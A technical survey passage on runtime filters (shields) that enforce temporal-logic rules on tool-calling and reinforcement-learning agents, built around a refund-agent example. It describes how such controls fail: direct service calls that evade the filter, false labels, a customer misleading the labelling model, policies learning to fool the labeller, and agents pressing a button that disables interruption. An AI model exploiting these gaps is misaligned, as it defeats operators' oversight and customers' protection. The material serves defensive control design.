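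For agents that call tools, the assumptions needed about the environment depend on the rule. The ban on refunding before a successful check needs no model of the customer or the service, because the agent can obey it whatever they do. This rule belongs at the top of Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking, provided that "verified" means only that the tool returned a success. The duty to refund needs an assumption about the service that the operator can test against records. A rule that only the rightful customer may receive money would need a model of how people steal and fake identities, and the critics' doubts apply fully to such a model.

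## Filtering the actions of a learned agent

A computed strategy gives only one call after each history, even when several would preserve the guarantee. While the refund agent has more calls left than it needs, for example, it can look up an order, answer a question or check identity. A language model is better placed to choose among these because it has the conversation as input. The designer therefore computes every call that preserves the guarantee in each state of the game, and the filter lets the policy make any of these calls and blocks the rest. The computation uses only the game, so it works even though nobody can interpret the policy.

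### Prohibitions have one most permissive filter

A *nondeterministic strategy* gives the agent a set of moves after each history instead of a single move. It is winning if every way of choosing from these sets wins, and *most permissive* if it also includes every winning strategy.

For a safety rule, such as the ban on refunding before a successful check, a most permissive strategy always exists when the rule is realizable. Let Z be the set of states from which the agent can obey the rule forever. In state s, the filter allows

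{Y : every permitted X gives δ(s, Y ∪ X) ∈ Z}

Every state in Z has at least one move that keeps the agent in Z however the environment replies, so an agent restricted to such moves never gets stuck and never leaves Z. After any other move, the environment can take the agent out of Z and then force a violation, so no winning strategy makes that move. For the ban on unverified refunds, the filter blocks only refund calls made before any check has succeeded.

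To enforce some prohibitions, the filter must block a call well before a violation would occur. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Each second, up to one litre flows out and, if the valve is open, between one and two litres flow in. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The filter, computed from a game with 602 states, blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow add six litres, so opening the valve at 94 could fill the tank.

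Filters for prohibitions are also easy to combine. The designer keeps only the moves that every filter allows, then repeatedly removes any state with no moves left, along with every move that could lead to it, until no such states remain. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) used this method for a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. They computed a filter for each possible safety requirement in advance, which took minutes, and combined the relevant ones while the robot was moving. Each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average, while recomputing the filter from scratch took up to five times as long. The robot never hit an obstacle. The filter had to treat everything beyond the range of the sensors as unsafe, because otherwise the robot might detect an obstacle only when it was already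 too close.

### Duties do not

Some LTLf formulas have no most permissive nondeterministic strategy. Zhu and De Giacomo's *Synthesis of Maximally Permissive Strategies for LTLf Specifications* (2022) proves this with the formula F b ("eventually b"), where b is an action that the agent can take at any time. A most permissive strategy would have to include every winning strategy for F b. If it allowed the agent to postpone b at every step, it would also allow the agent to postpone b forever, which loses. It must therefore require b by some step m. But a strategy that waits until step m + 1 also wins, and the nondeterministic strategy excludes it.

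The refund agent has this problem when a refund is awaiting confirmation and there is no step limit. One more order lookup is always harmless, but a filter that always allows one more lets the agent look up orders forever.

A learned policy may be rewarded for exploiting this. In an example from *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015), an agent earns 10 points for each step in one state and nothing for the action in another state that fulfils its "eventually" goal. Points earned later count for less, so the longer the agent waits, the less reward it loses by fulfilling the goal. Every winning strategy is therefore worse than one that waits a step longer, and the agent earns the most by never fulfilling its goal.

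Zhu and De Giacomo solve this with two nondeterministic strategies. The *deferring* strategy allows any move that keeps the agent in the winning region, and the *non-deferring* strategy allows only moves that bring it closer to acceptance. After a successful identity check, for example, the refund agent's deferring strategy allows every call, while its non-deferring strategy allows only a refund. They prove that the winning strategies are exactly those that always choose from the deferring moves and, from some step on, choose only from the non-deferring ones. In their paper, the agent sees the environment's move before choosing. If the agent moves first, a call qualifies only if it meets the strategy's condition for every permitted reply.

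The extra computation is small because the standard algorithm already produces the non-deferring moves when it checks realizability. Computing the deferring moves takes a few more Boolean operations on the decision diagrams. On 391 realizable benchmark problems, computing both sets took only slightly longer than computing a single strategy.

A filter can enforce the deferring moves, but it cannot enforce a switch "from some step on" unless someone sets a deadline, because no particular step is too late to switch.

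### A step budget restores the single filter

The requirement "satisfy the formula within H calls" is a safety property even if the formula itself is not, because an agent that misses the deadline does so at a definite step. A most permissive filter therefore exists again, and the designer can construct it from the distances that synthesis has already computed.

Let d(s) be the distance of state s, with d(s) = ∞ outside the winning region. Suppose the agent ends its own episodes and has h steps left. The filter then follows two rules:

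- It allows a call Y in state s only if d(δ(s, Y ∪ X)) ≤ h − 1 for every permitted reply X.
- It allows the agent to end the episode only if d(s) = 0.

**Theorem.** If the start state's distance is at most H, then every episode in which the policy makes only allowed moves ends within H calls, with a trace that satisfies the formula.

The proof shows, by induction on the number of calls made, that whenever h steps are left, the current state's distance is at most h. This is true at the start, where h = H. If it is true with h steps left and the policy makes an allowed call, the first rule ensures that the next state's distance is at most h − 1, which is the number of steps then left. The bound therefore holds throughout the episode. If the budget runs out, h = 0, so the distance is 0 and the state is accepting. If the policy ends the episode earlier, the second rule ensures that the state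 is accepting.

The policy also always has an allowed move. At distance 0 it can stop, and at any distance d between 1 and h it can make the strategy's call, which leads to a distance of at most d − 1, and so at most h − 1.

The proof assumes nothing about how the policy chooses actions, so the theorem holds even if the policy chooses at random, depends on every word of the conversation or tries to break the rules.

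The filter also blocks no more than necessary. For every blocked call, the environment has a permitted reply that leaves the agent at distance h or more with only h − 1 steps left. The environment can then keep the formula false until the budget runs out, so no strategy that guarantees success in time makes that call.

For the refund agent, the whole filter fits in a table. Each entry is the smallest number of steps left, counting the proposed call, at which the filter allows the call:

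| State | Distance | Check | Refund | Confirm | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0a. Not verified, no failed checks | 5 | 5 | never | 6 | 6 |
| 0b. Not verified, one failed check | 4 | 4 | never | 5 | 5 |
| 0c. Not verified, two failed checks | 3 | 3 | never | 4 | 4 |
| 1. Verified | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2. Refund awaiting confirmation | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3. Refund confirmed (may stop) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

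With a budget of six calls, the agent may start by looking up an order. With five calls left, the filter blocks a second lookup and allows only an identity check. If the check succeeds, the agent can look up orders again.

The filter needs to store only the automaton, one distance per state and a counter for the remaining steps. If episodes always last exactly H calls, the first rule instead requires every reply to lead to a state from which the agent can guarantee acceptance after exactly h − 1 more steps.

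### What a monitor lets through

A simpler filter can use a monitor to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the formula, and block a call only if none would remain after it. This doesn't require solving a game, but it assumes that the environment will respond in ways that allow the formula to be satisfied.

Suppose the refund agent has five calls left, has not yet checked identity, and proposes an order lookup. The monitor allows the lookup because it would leave four calls, and a successful check, a refund and a confirmation take only three. The environment then fails the next two checks, leaving the agent with two calls when it needs three to satisfy the formula. The agent made no mistake after the lookup, and the monitor could not have blocked the failures because the environment determines the results of checks, but the game-based filter would have blocked the lookup.

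Prohibitions can have the same problem. When the tank holds 94 litres, a monitor would let the agent open the valve, because the water might flow out as fast as it flows in. If it doesn't, the tank may be full three seconds later, and the rule against changing the valve too soon prevents the agent from closing it in time.

A monitor enforces the ban on unverified refunds as well as the game-based filter does. Whether a refund breaks this rule depends only on what has already happened, so both block exactly the same calls. The choice between them matters only when the environment can turn a call that looks harmless into a violation.

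The game-based filter's stronger guarantee also makes it more restrictive. With a budget of five calls, it stops the agent from greeting the customer before the first identity check, because a reply counts as a call. If checks succeed 90% of the time, as before, greeting first lowers the chance of finishing in time from 99.9% to 99%. Many operators would accept that reduction and could use the monitor instead, but raising the budget to six calls would allow the greeting and keep the full guarantee.

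### Blocking cannot make an agent act

The theorem assumes that the policy keeps choosing allowed moves, which a filter that only blocks moves cannot ensure. With one call left and a refund awaiting confirmation, the filter allows only a confirmation, but the policy can keep proposing order lookups or propose nothing. If rejected proposals don't count towards the budget, the episode stalls with the refund unconfirmed.

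Computer security researchers had already studied this limitation. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves that a mechanism that watches a program's steps and terminates it when it is about to violate a policy can enforce only safety properties. Firewalls and most security mechanisms in operating systems work this way. Such a mechanism can use only what has happened so far, and the program might end at any moment, so every partial run it allows must already comply with the policy. It therefore can't enforce a duty like F refund, because the agent's trace violates the formula until the agent makes a refund, and terminating the agent before then would make the violation permanent.

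The converse of Schneider's result is false, because some safety properties cannot be enforced by termination. One of his examples of a safety property is a limit on how long a user may have to wait for a resource. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé et al., 2012) explains why such limits are a problem. It distinguishes actions that a mechanism can prevent from actions that it can only observe, such as clock ticks. A mechanism can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" because it can prevent logins. It cannot enforce "deliver within three time units of a request". If three ticks pass after a request without a delivery, the policy still holds, but the next tick violates it, and the mechanism cannot prevent that tick.

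If a finite automaton can express a rule, an algorithm can decide whether blocking actions is enough to enforce it, using memory polynomial in the size of the input. Basin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide this in every case for context-free rules, which can require, for example, equal numbers of refunds and confirmations.

The refund agent's budget counts calls, so a blocking filter can keep the budget from running out by rejecting proposed calls. But time passes even when the filter rejects a call, so blocking alone can't ensure that a customer gets the expected confirmation within ten minutes.

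To guarantee that the agent fulfills its duties, the filter must be able to make calls itself. Mechanisms that can insert actions as well as suppress them can enforce strictly more than safety properties. For example, after three rejected proposals, or a minute without any proposal, the filter could make the computed strategy's next call. That call is always allowed while the formula is unsatisfied, so the induction still holds. Once the formula is true, the filter can end the episode. As long as rejected proposals don't use up the budget, every episode satisfies the formula within H calls, even if the policy never proposes anything acceptable and the filter runs the computed strategy from beginning to end.

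Inserting a call can be difficult because the automaton indicates that a refund is due but doesn't contain the order number or the amount. The designer can write a fixed routine for checking identity or sending a confirmation, but may have to leave the details of the refund to the policy. The guarantee then depends again on the policy supplying them correctly.

### What the guarantee depends on

The filter must observe every action. If the agent can run code that contacts the payment service directly, it can issue a refund that never appears in the trace. The filter also needs the result of each call, because the next state depends on it. The labels must be correct too, because the filter cannot distinguish a false report of success from a true one.

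The environment model must also allow for everything that really happens. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the filter only has to work in environments that fit the model, so the agent wins automatically once the environment departs from it. From then on, the filter allows every action, including an unverified refund after a third failed check.

As with the formula, the designer can fix this by keeping the ban independent of the assumption. The designer computes a separate filter for the ban alone and allows a call only if both filters allow it. As long as the model is correct, the second filter blocks nothing extra, because the main filter already blocks every unverified refund. Georgescu and colleagues instead repair the specification when an assumption fails.

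Giving several agents separate filters can also block actions that would be safe. Suppose two refund agents share a limit that leaves room for one more refund. If each filter has to be safe whatever the other agent does, both filters block the refund and the customer gets nothing. A central filter that sees both proposals avoids this, but it requires the agents to coordinate at every step.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives each agent a rule that the others can rely on. If one agent's filter never lets it use the remaining refund, the other agent's filter can safely let that agent use it. Because each filter may depend on the rules that the others enforce, the algorithm has to verify all the rules together. During training, the system searches the verified sets of rules for the one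 that earns the team the most reward. The method covers only safety properties.

### Filters in reinforcement learning

Most experience with such filters comes from reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues proposed computing a permissive strategy and letting a learner search for the best behaviour within it. Alshiekh and colleagues later made the idea practical for neural networks and tested it on robots in grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. Computing the filters took at most two seconds in the examples for which they report a time. The filtered car never crashed and learned faster than the unfiltered one, which still crashed at the end of training. In Seaquest, the filter prevented all violations without changing the agent's performance.

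How the filter corrected the learner also affected the results. When the filter replaced an unsafe action, the learner could either receive a penalty for proposing it or credit the proposal with the replacement's reward. The learner could also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the filter took the first safe one. In the larger grid world, the only version that found the best path submitted three ranked actions and received no penalties. Without penalties, nothing trains the learner to stop proposing unsafe actions, since the filter always replaces them. Penalties don't guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions either, so the filter must stay in place after training in both cases.

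These filters enforced only safety properties. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) extended filtering to duties on runs that never end. Its filter, called a STAR, changes the probabilities with which a trained policy chooses its actions. It sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero. For a duty, it counts how many times the agent could have made progress but did not, multiplies the count by an enforcement parameter γ, and adds the result to the probability of each action that would make progress. It then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1, removes any action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ, and rescales again.

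Suppose a policy that must confirm a refund chooses the confirmation with probability 0.05 and an order lookup with probability 0.95. With γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.1, ten lookups in a row raise the probability of a confirmation to (0.05 + 1)/(1 + 1), or about 53%. After 85 lookups, the probability of another lookup has dropped to the threshold, so the filter removes that option and the agent must confirm. With γ = 1, the agent must confirm after nine lookups. A step-budget filter leaves the policy unchanged while there are steps to spare, then forces the confirmation. In an episode of six calls, a STAR with either setting would act too late to guarantee anything.

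STARs are better suited to services that run indefinitely. The designer needs to know which states can follow each action, but not how likely each state is. From any state in the winning region, the filtered policy satisfies the specification, either in every run or with probability 1, depending on which version the designer computes. If the agent can win from every state, the designer can also choose γ and θ so that the discounted reward, in which later rewards count for less, is as close as desired to the unfiltered policy's.

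The main experiment ran a robot for 100,000 steps in each of 383 randomly generated grids. The robot was trained to collect rewards but also had to keep returning to a target region. A simpler method, adding some randomness to the policy so that the robot reached the target by chance, rarely got it there. STARs got it there much more often at a similar average reward. They were not compared with the closest existing filters, because the software for those filters was not accessible. In a second test, a simulated lunar lander had learned to touch down safely but not necessarily on its landing pad, and a STAR guided it to the pad.

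All of these methods need some model of the environment. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) starts without one and builds an automaton from the agent's experience during training. The automaton merges histories that seem to lead to the same behaviour, so the filter can sometimes block a dangerous action before the agent has tried it. Merging too readily would make the filter block harmless actions, so the algorithm requires a long stretch of matching behaviour before it merges two histories. The filter allows any action it has no information about, because otherwise the agent could not explore.

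In their experiments, this filter significantly reduced the number of undesired events during training, but it cannot rule them out, because the agent may have to experience a new kind of failure before the filter can block it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also learn their model from data, but they obtain a guarantee that holds with high confidence. Their filter restricts the policy's action probabilities, so it can allow a risky action occasionally but not every time.

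## Errors in the formula and in its propositions

A filter enforces a formula on the trace that its software records. The theorem about the filter stays true even if the formula doesn't correctly express the designer's rule, or if the recorded propositions don't match what happened. In either case, the agent can break the intended rule while the monitor reports that the specification is satisfied.

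### How often people misread temporal logic

Suppose a designer wants the agent to make exactly one refund and writes F(refund ∧ Xʷ G ¬refund), meaning "at some point there is a refund, and after it there are no more". This formula allows any number of earlier refunds. On a finite trace it is equivalent to F refund, because every episode with a refund has a last one. A correct version is F refund ∧ G(refund → Xʷ G ¬refund).

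Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, found that 14 people made essentially this mistake when writing formulas about coloured lights. Among their respondents, 24 people reached through a 2023 symposium on finite-trace logics in AI made errors in 34% of the formulas they wrote. Many of them answered in a 15-minute slot, so haste may explain some of the errors. Students who had just had lectures on LTLf did somewhat better, getting 21% wrong in one year and 25% in the next.

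*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2022), an earlier study of LTL on infinite traces, found similar problems. When translating English into formulas, students got 47% of their answers wrong and researchers got 28% wrong. Translating formulas into English was easier, with error rates of 23–24% for students and 15% for researchers. The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out a G. In the refund rules, this would turn G(refund → F confirm) into refund → F confirm, which applies only to a refund at step 1. The ban on unverified refunds already rules out a refund at that step, so the agent would never have to confirm anything.

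*STL* (2023) tested how well people can validate a system from its temporal logic specification. It concluded that such specifications are not inherently interpretable and that experts overestimate how interpretable they are. Human review is therefore a weak safeguard against errors in the formula.

### How accurately language models translate rules

Language models now translate simple rules into temporal logic well, but they still make many mistakes with nested ones. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, compared translators on three benchmarks. They counted a formula as correct only if it was equivalent to the intended one:

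| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot instructions | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Sentences with nested formulas | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| Commands for a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The paper's own small model selects from fixed options instead of generating text, so all its formulas are well-formed, but up to a third of them are wrong. The benchmarks use LTL on infinite traces, so they don't test the choice between strong and weak next.

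If each of the 20 rules in a rulebook has a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are right is only about 54%.

In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) measured what makes a rule hard to translate. Accuracy fell with longer formulas, more deeply nested operators and larger automata. The length of the English sentence mattered much less. Their best model, Claude Opus 4.7, got 69% of the formulas right when the sentences already used the names of the propositions, but only 48% when it also had to match ordinary descriptions to regions on a robot's map. An apparent model error can also come from unclear English. The team reviewed the sentences on which every model had failed and rewrote 29% of all paraphrases in the benchmark, which raised the average score by about ten points.

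Models also drop parts of a rule. One requirement in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) allows only the person who started a call to talk, while everyone else may only listen. The generated formulas often covered only the speaker or only the listeners. Models also make errors when a requirement leaves its timing implicit. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o, now an old model, correctly translated only 49 of 112 requirements from two real aerospace systems.

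*LTLGuard* (2026) reports that restricting the output to valid syntax and supplying relevant examples improves translation, especially by models that are weak in temporal logic. But valid syntax is weak evidence of the right meaning. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 86.2% of the translator's formulas were well-formed, satisfiable and non-trivial, but only 27.8% matched the intended meaning.

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) describes objects, a starting situation, possible actions and a goal, rather than rules about the order of events, so results for translation into it are a separate matter. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL were correct. By contrast, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, found that six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of 90 test cases correctly.

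Much of the difference probably comes from the task, because Balyo and colleagues asked only for the goal and supplied everything else. PDDL could not express half of their goals, and the correct answer in those cases was to say so. Each model still produced a formal goal for two to four of these 45 cases.

Translating a whole planning problem leaves more room for error. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, accepted a translation only if it parsed, a planner could solve it, the plan passed validation, and a second language model found no mismatch with the description. Accepted translations still often differed from the reference problem, including in extra runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

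### Rules that hold because nothing triggers them

A correct formula can also be satisfied *vacuously*, meaning that its trigger never occurs. If the designer omits the requirement to make refunds, an agent that never makes one satisfies G(refund → F confirm) in every episode. Ten thousand such episodes would provide no evidence that the agent confirms its refunds.

One can detect this on a trace by replacing part of the formula with the constant that makes the formula hardest to satisfy. For example, replacing "confirm" with "false" turns the rule into G ¬refund. If the trace also satisfies this stricter formula, the confirmation made no difference.

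In a September 2026 audit, *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) applied this test to policies trained by reinforcement learning. The *vacuity score* of a part of the formula is the share of successful episodes in which that part made no difference. The environments were small enough to compute these scores exactly. The audit also computed the lowest score that any sufficiently compliant policy could achieve, which shows whether the environment makes the rule's vacuity unavoidable.

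In the main experiment, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole. If it steps on an activation square, it must later visit a reset square. One successful route passes through both squares, and an equally short one avoids the activation square. Bacchiani trained 50 policies with each of three rewards. The first reward covered only the ordinary task, the second gave the agent credit at the end if it had satisfied the formula, and the third added credit for getting closer to satisfying it.

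The successful policies all earned the same task reward but differed in how they satisfied the reset rule. The average vacuity score was 24 percentage points higher than for comparable policies with the second reward, 17 points lower with the third, and not clearly different with the ordinary task reward. The map allowed a score of zero, so the policies that avoided the activation square did not have to. Their success rate is not evidence that they would visit the reset square after landing on the activation square.

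The other environments gave different results:

| Environment | Result |
|---|---|
| Taxi with a maintenance rule | Every policy avoided the situation that triggers the rule |
| Water tank | The two rewards based on the formula produced policies that exercised the switching rules, which the dynamics made unavoidable |
| Office deliveries | About half the policies left each delivery order unused, but the choice of reward did not explain which |
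| Grid with a button that disables interruption | With the task reward alone, 47 of 50 policies pressed the button; with either reward based on the formula, none did |
| Grid with bombs | Only the reward with credit for progress produced compliant policies, in 28 of 28 runs |

Bacchiani proves that weakening a rule, training again and comparing the two policies can fail to show whether the rule influenced training. A policy that always satisfies the original formula also satisfies the weaker one, so it is optimal in both cases, and any difference between the trained policies may come from the learner's choice among equally good options. Training one policy to visit the activation square and another to avoid it, which are incompatible goals, did produce clearly different policies.

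Computing exact scores is infeasible for a language-model agent, but the replacement test works on any recorded trace. An operator can use the test to estimate how often each rule mattered, then stage episodes that trigger the rules the agent has been avoiding.

### Checking a formula before using it

A designer who struggles with formulas can have them translated back into plain language. In Bayat and colleagues' system, fixed templates turn the formula into an English sentence, and the user must approve it before synthesis begins. However, the template for φ U ψ is "φ holds until ψ holds", which many readers would also use for weak until. In *Little Tricky Logic*, about half of one group of students confused the two operators. Bayat and colleagues left the effect of user approval on the final controllers to future work.

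The designer can avoid the ambiguity by using test traces. To choose between W and U in the identity rule, the designer only has to decide whether to accept an episode in which the customer just asks for opening hours.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, automate this for LTLf. Their program lists every formula up to a given size that agrees with the user's answers so far. It then computes a trace on which two of them disagree and asks the user whether that trace is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one formula. In tests on 36 target formulas, the program found every target when it compared all the candidates. It needed fewer than seven questions on average after ten initial traces, even though some searches involved millions of formulas.

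The tests used a simulated user who never made mistakes. If a real user gave a wrong answer, the program would eliminate the intended formula and never reconsider it. The program also can't find the intended formula if it is larger than the maximum formula size.

The user can check the final formula statistically by judging random traces. If the formula agrees with the user on all P traces, then with confidence 1 − δ it misclassifies at most a fraction ln(1/δ)/P of traces drawn in the same way. For 95% confidence and an error of at most 1%, the user has to judge 300 traces. The bound doesn't cover traces chosen in other ways, such as by a customer who looks for cases that the formula misclassifies.

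A tool can find some mistakes without the user's help by checking whether a set of rules is satisfiable, whether an agent can guarantee it, and whether each rule is compatible with its own trigger. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues asked people to describe G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)), which looks like a rule for a blinking light. Every red step requires another two steps later, so no finite trace with a red step can satisfy the formula. Seven answers missed this. A trace with no red step does satisfy the formula, but adding F red makes it unsatisfiable, which exposes the conflict.

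*Mutation* shows whether the test traces can detect small errors in the formula. The designer makes a small change to the formula, such as deleting a G, and checks whether any test trace gets a different verdict. If none does, the tests can't distinguish the original formula from the altered one. For G(refund → F confirm), a trace with a successful check and then an unconfirmed refund would reveal the missing G. Roy and Huang's method for finding a trace on which two formulas disagree can supply such tests automatically. If it proves that no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent.

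### How events become propositions

Even a correct formula is only as reliable as its *labelling*, the procedure that decides which propositions hold at each step. Labels based on exact fields are usually the most reliable. The tool name shows whether the agent called the check, refund or confirmation tool, and a status field shows whether the check succeeded. But a status of "success" may mean only that the identity service received the request, and a software update may change the field's meaning.

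A result can also be recorded at the wrong step. Suppose the agent starts an identity check and makes a refund before the result arrives, and the software records the result at the same step as the refund. The recorded trace is {check}, {refund, verified}. It satisfies ¬refund W verified, because the formula forbids refunds only at steps before the first one where verified is true. A monitor that reads this trace afterwards will accept a refund that the agent made too early.

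A database lookup can show the effect of a call rather than the reply to it, for example by confirming that a refund appears in the accounts. But the database may be a few seconds out of date, so a refund that has just gone through can appear to be missing. The record can also change between the lookup and the agent's next call. Looking up the wrong key is a worse error. For example, the lookup might show that the owner of the order once passed an identity check when the person in the chat is someone else.

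Some propositions depend on text, such as "the customer has agreed to a partial refund". A language model can label these, but it may misread an ambiguous sentence. A customer may also deliberately mislead it, for example by writing that a colleague has already completed the identity check. Such errors tend to recur within an episode because the misleading sentence stays in the conversation. Labels can also vary from run to run. Balyo and colleagues note that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness.

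### What one wrong label can do

Suppose an episode has 30 labels and each is wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26% of episodes have at least one error. If the errors are related, this share can range from 1%, when they all occur in the same episodes, to 30%, the sum of the individual chances, when no episode has more than one. To keep the share below 1% however the errors are related, each label must be wrong less than once in 3,000 times.

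Many label errors are harmless, but a single false "verified" is enough to let a forbidden refund through. In this example, the agent has a budget of five calls:

| Step | What happens | Recorded propositions | State according to the filter | Actual state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An identity check fails | {check, verified} | 1. Verified | 0b. Not verified, one failed check |
| 2 | The agent makes a refund | {refund} | 2. Refund awaiting confirmation | 4. Violated |
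| 3 | The agent confirms it | {confirm} | 3. Refund confirmed | 4. Violated |

The filter makes no mistake here, because the recorded trace satisfies the formula. The opposite error, a missed success, mostly just delays the agent, which has to repeat the check. But three missed successes in a row look like three failed checks, so the filter treats the assumption of at most two failures as false even though the identity service is working correctly.

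A designer can choose which kind of error to risk by using two versions of each doubtful proposition. "Surely verified" is true only when the evidence is strong, and "possibly refunded" is true unless the evidence rules a refund out. The cautious version of the refund rules is

(¬possibly refunded W surely verified) ∧ G(possibly refunded → F surely confirmed) ∧ F surely refunded

If the "surely" labels are never wrongly true and the "possibly" labels are never wrongly false, every recorded trace that satisfies this formula comes from an episode that satisfies the original rules. The cautious version may need more steps and may be unrealizable if strong evidence is not always available.

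Checking a label twice helps only if the errors have different causes. If a language model wrongly labels 1% of unverified customers as "verified", and a second labeller has the same error rate but makes its errors independently, both will be wrong for only 0.01% of those customers. If the same misleading sentence causes both labellers' errors, the rate stays at 1%. A database lookup is therefore usually a better second check than another call to the same model.

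When the error rates are known, the agent can handle the hidden information by assigning a probability to each automaton state and issuing a refund only if the customer is very likely to be verified. That probability also depends on the share of customers who are unverified. With a 1% error rate in both directions, a "verified" label is wrong about once in 1,900 times if 5% of customers are unverified, but once in 100 times if half of them are. An operator who measured the labeller on ordinary customers would therefore underestimate the risk from a group of fraudsters.

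If training rewards the agent based on the recorded trace, a false "verified" label earns the same reward as a correct one, so the policy may learn to produce messages that mislead the labeller into recording it.

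## Enforcing rules on language-model agents that call tools

Filters for language-model agents differ mainly in the test they apply to a proposed call. In *AgentSpec* (2025), each rule combines a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, if the agent attempts a financial transaction and the amount is above a threshold, the user is asked to confirm it. Three later systems state rules about the order of calls more directly, as temporal formulas or something close to them.

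Agent-C (Kamath et al., December 2025) and ContrAgent (Xiao et al., September 2026) are monitors. Both allow a call if some continuation could still satisfy the rules, so they can allow one after which the environment can force a violation. MENTOR (Anand et al., October 2026) uses synthesis. Anand and colleagues turn a written manual into a game between the agent and its environment, and compute from the game which calls to block and which to recommend. All three systems can enforce prohibitions, but none can guarantee that an agent performs its duties.

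### Checking each call with a constraint solver

Agent-C records each tool call, with its arguments and result, in a trace. Its rules can require one call to come before or after another, a call to occur at some point, or every call to a tool to meet a condition. In the retail example, the agent may look up an order only if an earlier call found the user's ID and the order belongs to that user. This rule specifies whose identity the agent must have checked, which the refund formula in the running example could not express.

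The rules can also use facts from the company's database, which Agent-C reads just before each call. One such fact is whether a refund would go to the original payment method. If the agent tries to send the money to a PayPal account instead, Agent-C blocks the call. Kamath and colleagues assume that nothing else changes the database between the read and the call.

The language has no "next" operator, so a rule can't require a confirmation immediately after a refund. A rule about a later call also can't mention that call's result, so the designer can require the agent to call the confirmation tool at some point after a refund, but can't require the confirmation to succeed.

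To test a proposed call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and all the rules into one first-order formula. The constraint solver Z3 then uses the formula to search for a finite continuation that satisfies the rules. If it finds one, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again. After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C adds an error message to the record, which the model reads before its next turn.

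When the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call, the solver checks whether the trace may end there. If not, for example because a refund still lacks its confirmation, the session ends with an error status. Agent-C can report the missing confirmation but can't make the agent send it. Kamath and colleagues prove that every session that ends normally complies with the rules, but their theorem doesn't cover sessions that end in an error.

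Dantas and colleagues classify Agent-C and AgentSpec as runtime monitoring and conclude that such systems' guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. This criticism is fair for duties, but it understates what Agent-C guarantees for prohibitions, because Agent-C's theorem covers whole sessions of any length.

### What 100% conformance means

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, and added 17 adversarial tasks in each domain, in which the user wants something the policy forbids. With Agent-C, both frontier models conformed to the policy in every task. Without it, their rates varied widely:

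| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no filter | GPT-5, no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, ordinary (115) | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Airline, ordinary (50) | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Retail, adversarial (17) | 23.5% | 70.6% |
| Airline, adversarial (17) | 47.1% | 78.4% |

Sonnet's overall rate of 77.4% is an average weighted by the number of tasks, and Agent-C raises it to 100%. More than half of the tasks are ordinary retail tasks, so the overall rate doesn't show how badly Sonnet did against hostile customers.

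Agent-C also slightly increased the share of ordinary tasks that Sonnet completed within the policy, from 76.5% to 80.5% in retail and from 42.0% to 43.5% in airline. A task counts as a failure if the agent broke a rule while completing it, so steering the agent from a violation to a permitted route raises this share.

The 100% refers to the policy as the researchers encoded it in Agent-C's language. The theorem already implies this result for sessions that end normally, so the experiment mostly confirms that the software works. It provides little evidence about whether the encoding captures the written policy.

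The encoded condition for user confirmation is especially weak. The policy requires the agent to get the user's explicit confirmation before certain changes, but Agent-C reads only tool calls, so the researchers gave the agent an extra tool, *action_confirmed*, to record that the user has approved. An agent that calls this tool without asking the user satisfies the formula but breaks the policy.

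Claude Sonnet 4.5 could also write the rules from the policy text. With these rules, the small model Qwen3-8B conformed in every ordinary retail task and completed 42.1% of them, the same results as with the handwritten rules. The generated rules included some unnecessary checks, but these evidently did little harm.

### Four verdicts on an unfinished session

ContrAgent expresses each rule, or *contract*, as two LTLf formulas, an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must keep. After every action, each formula is currently satisfied, permanently satisfied, currently violated, or permanently violated, the same four verdicts that Winkler and colleagues use. An open duty is "currently violated" until the agent performs it.

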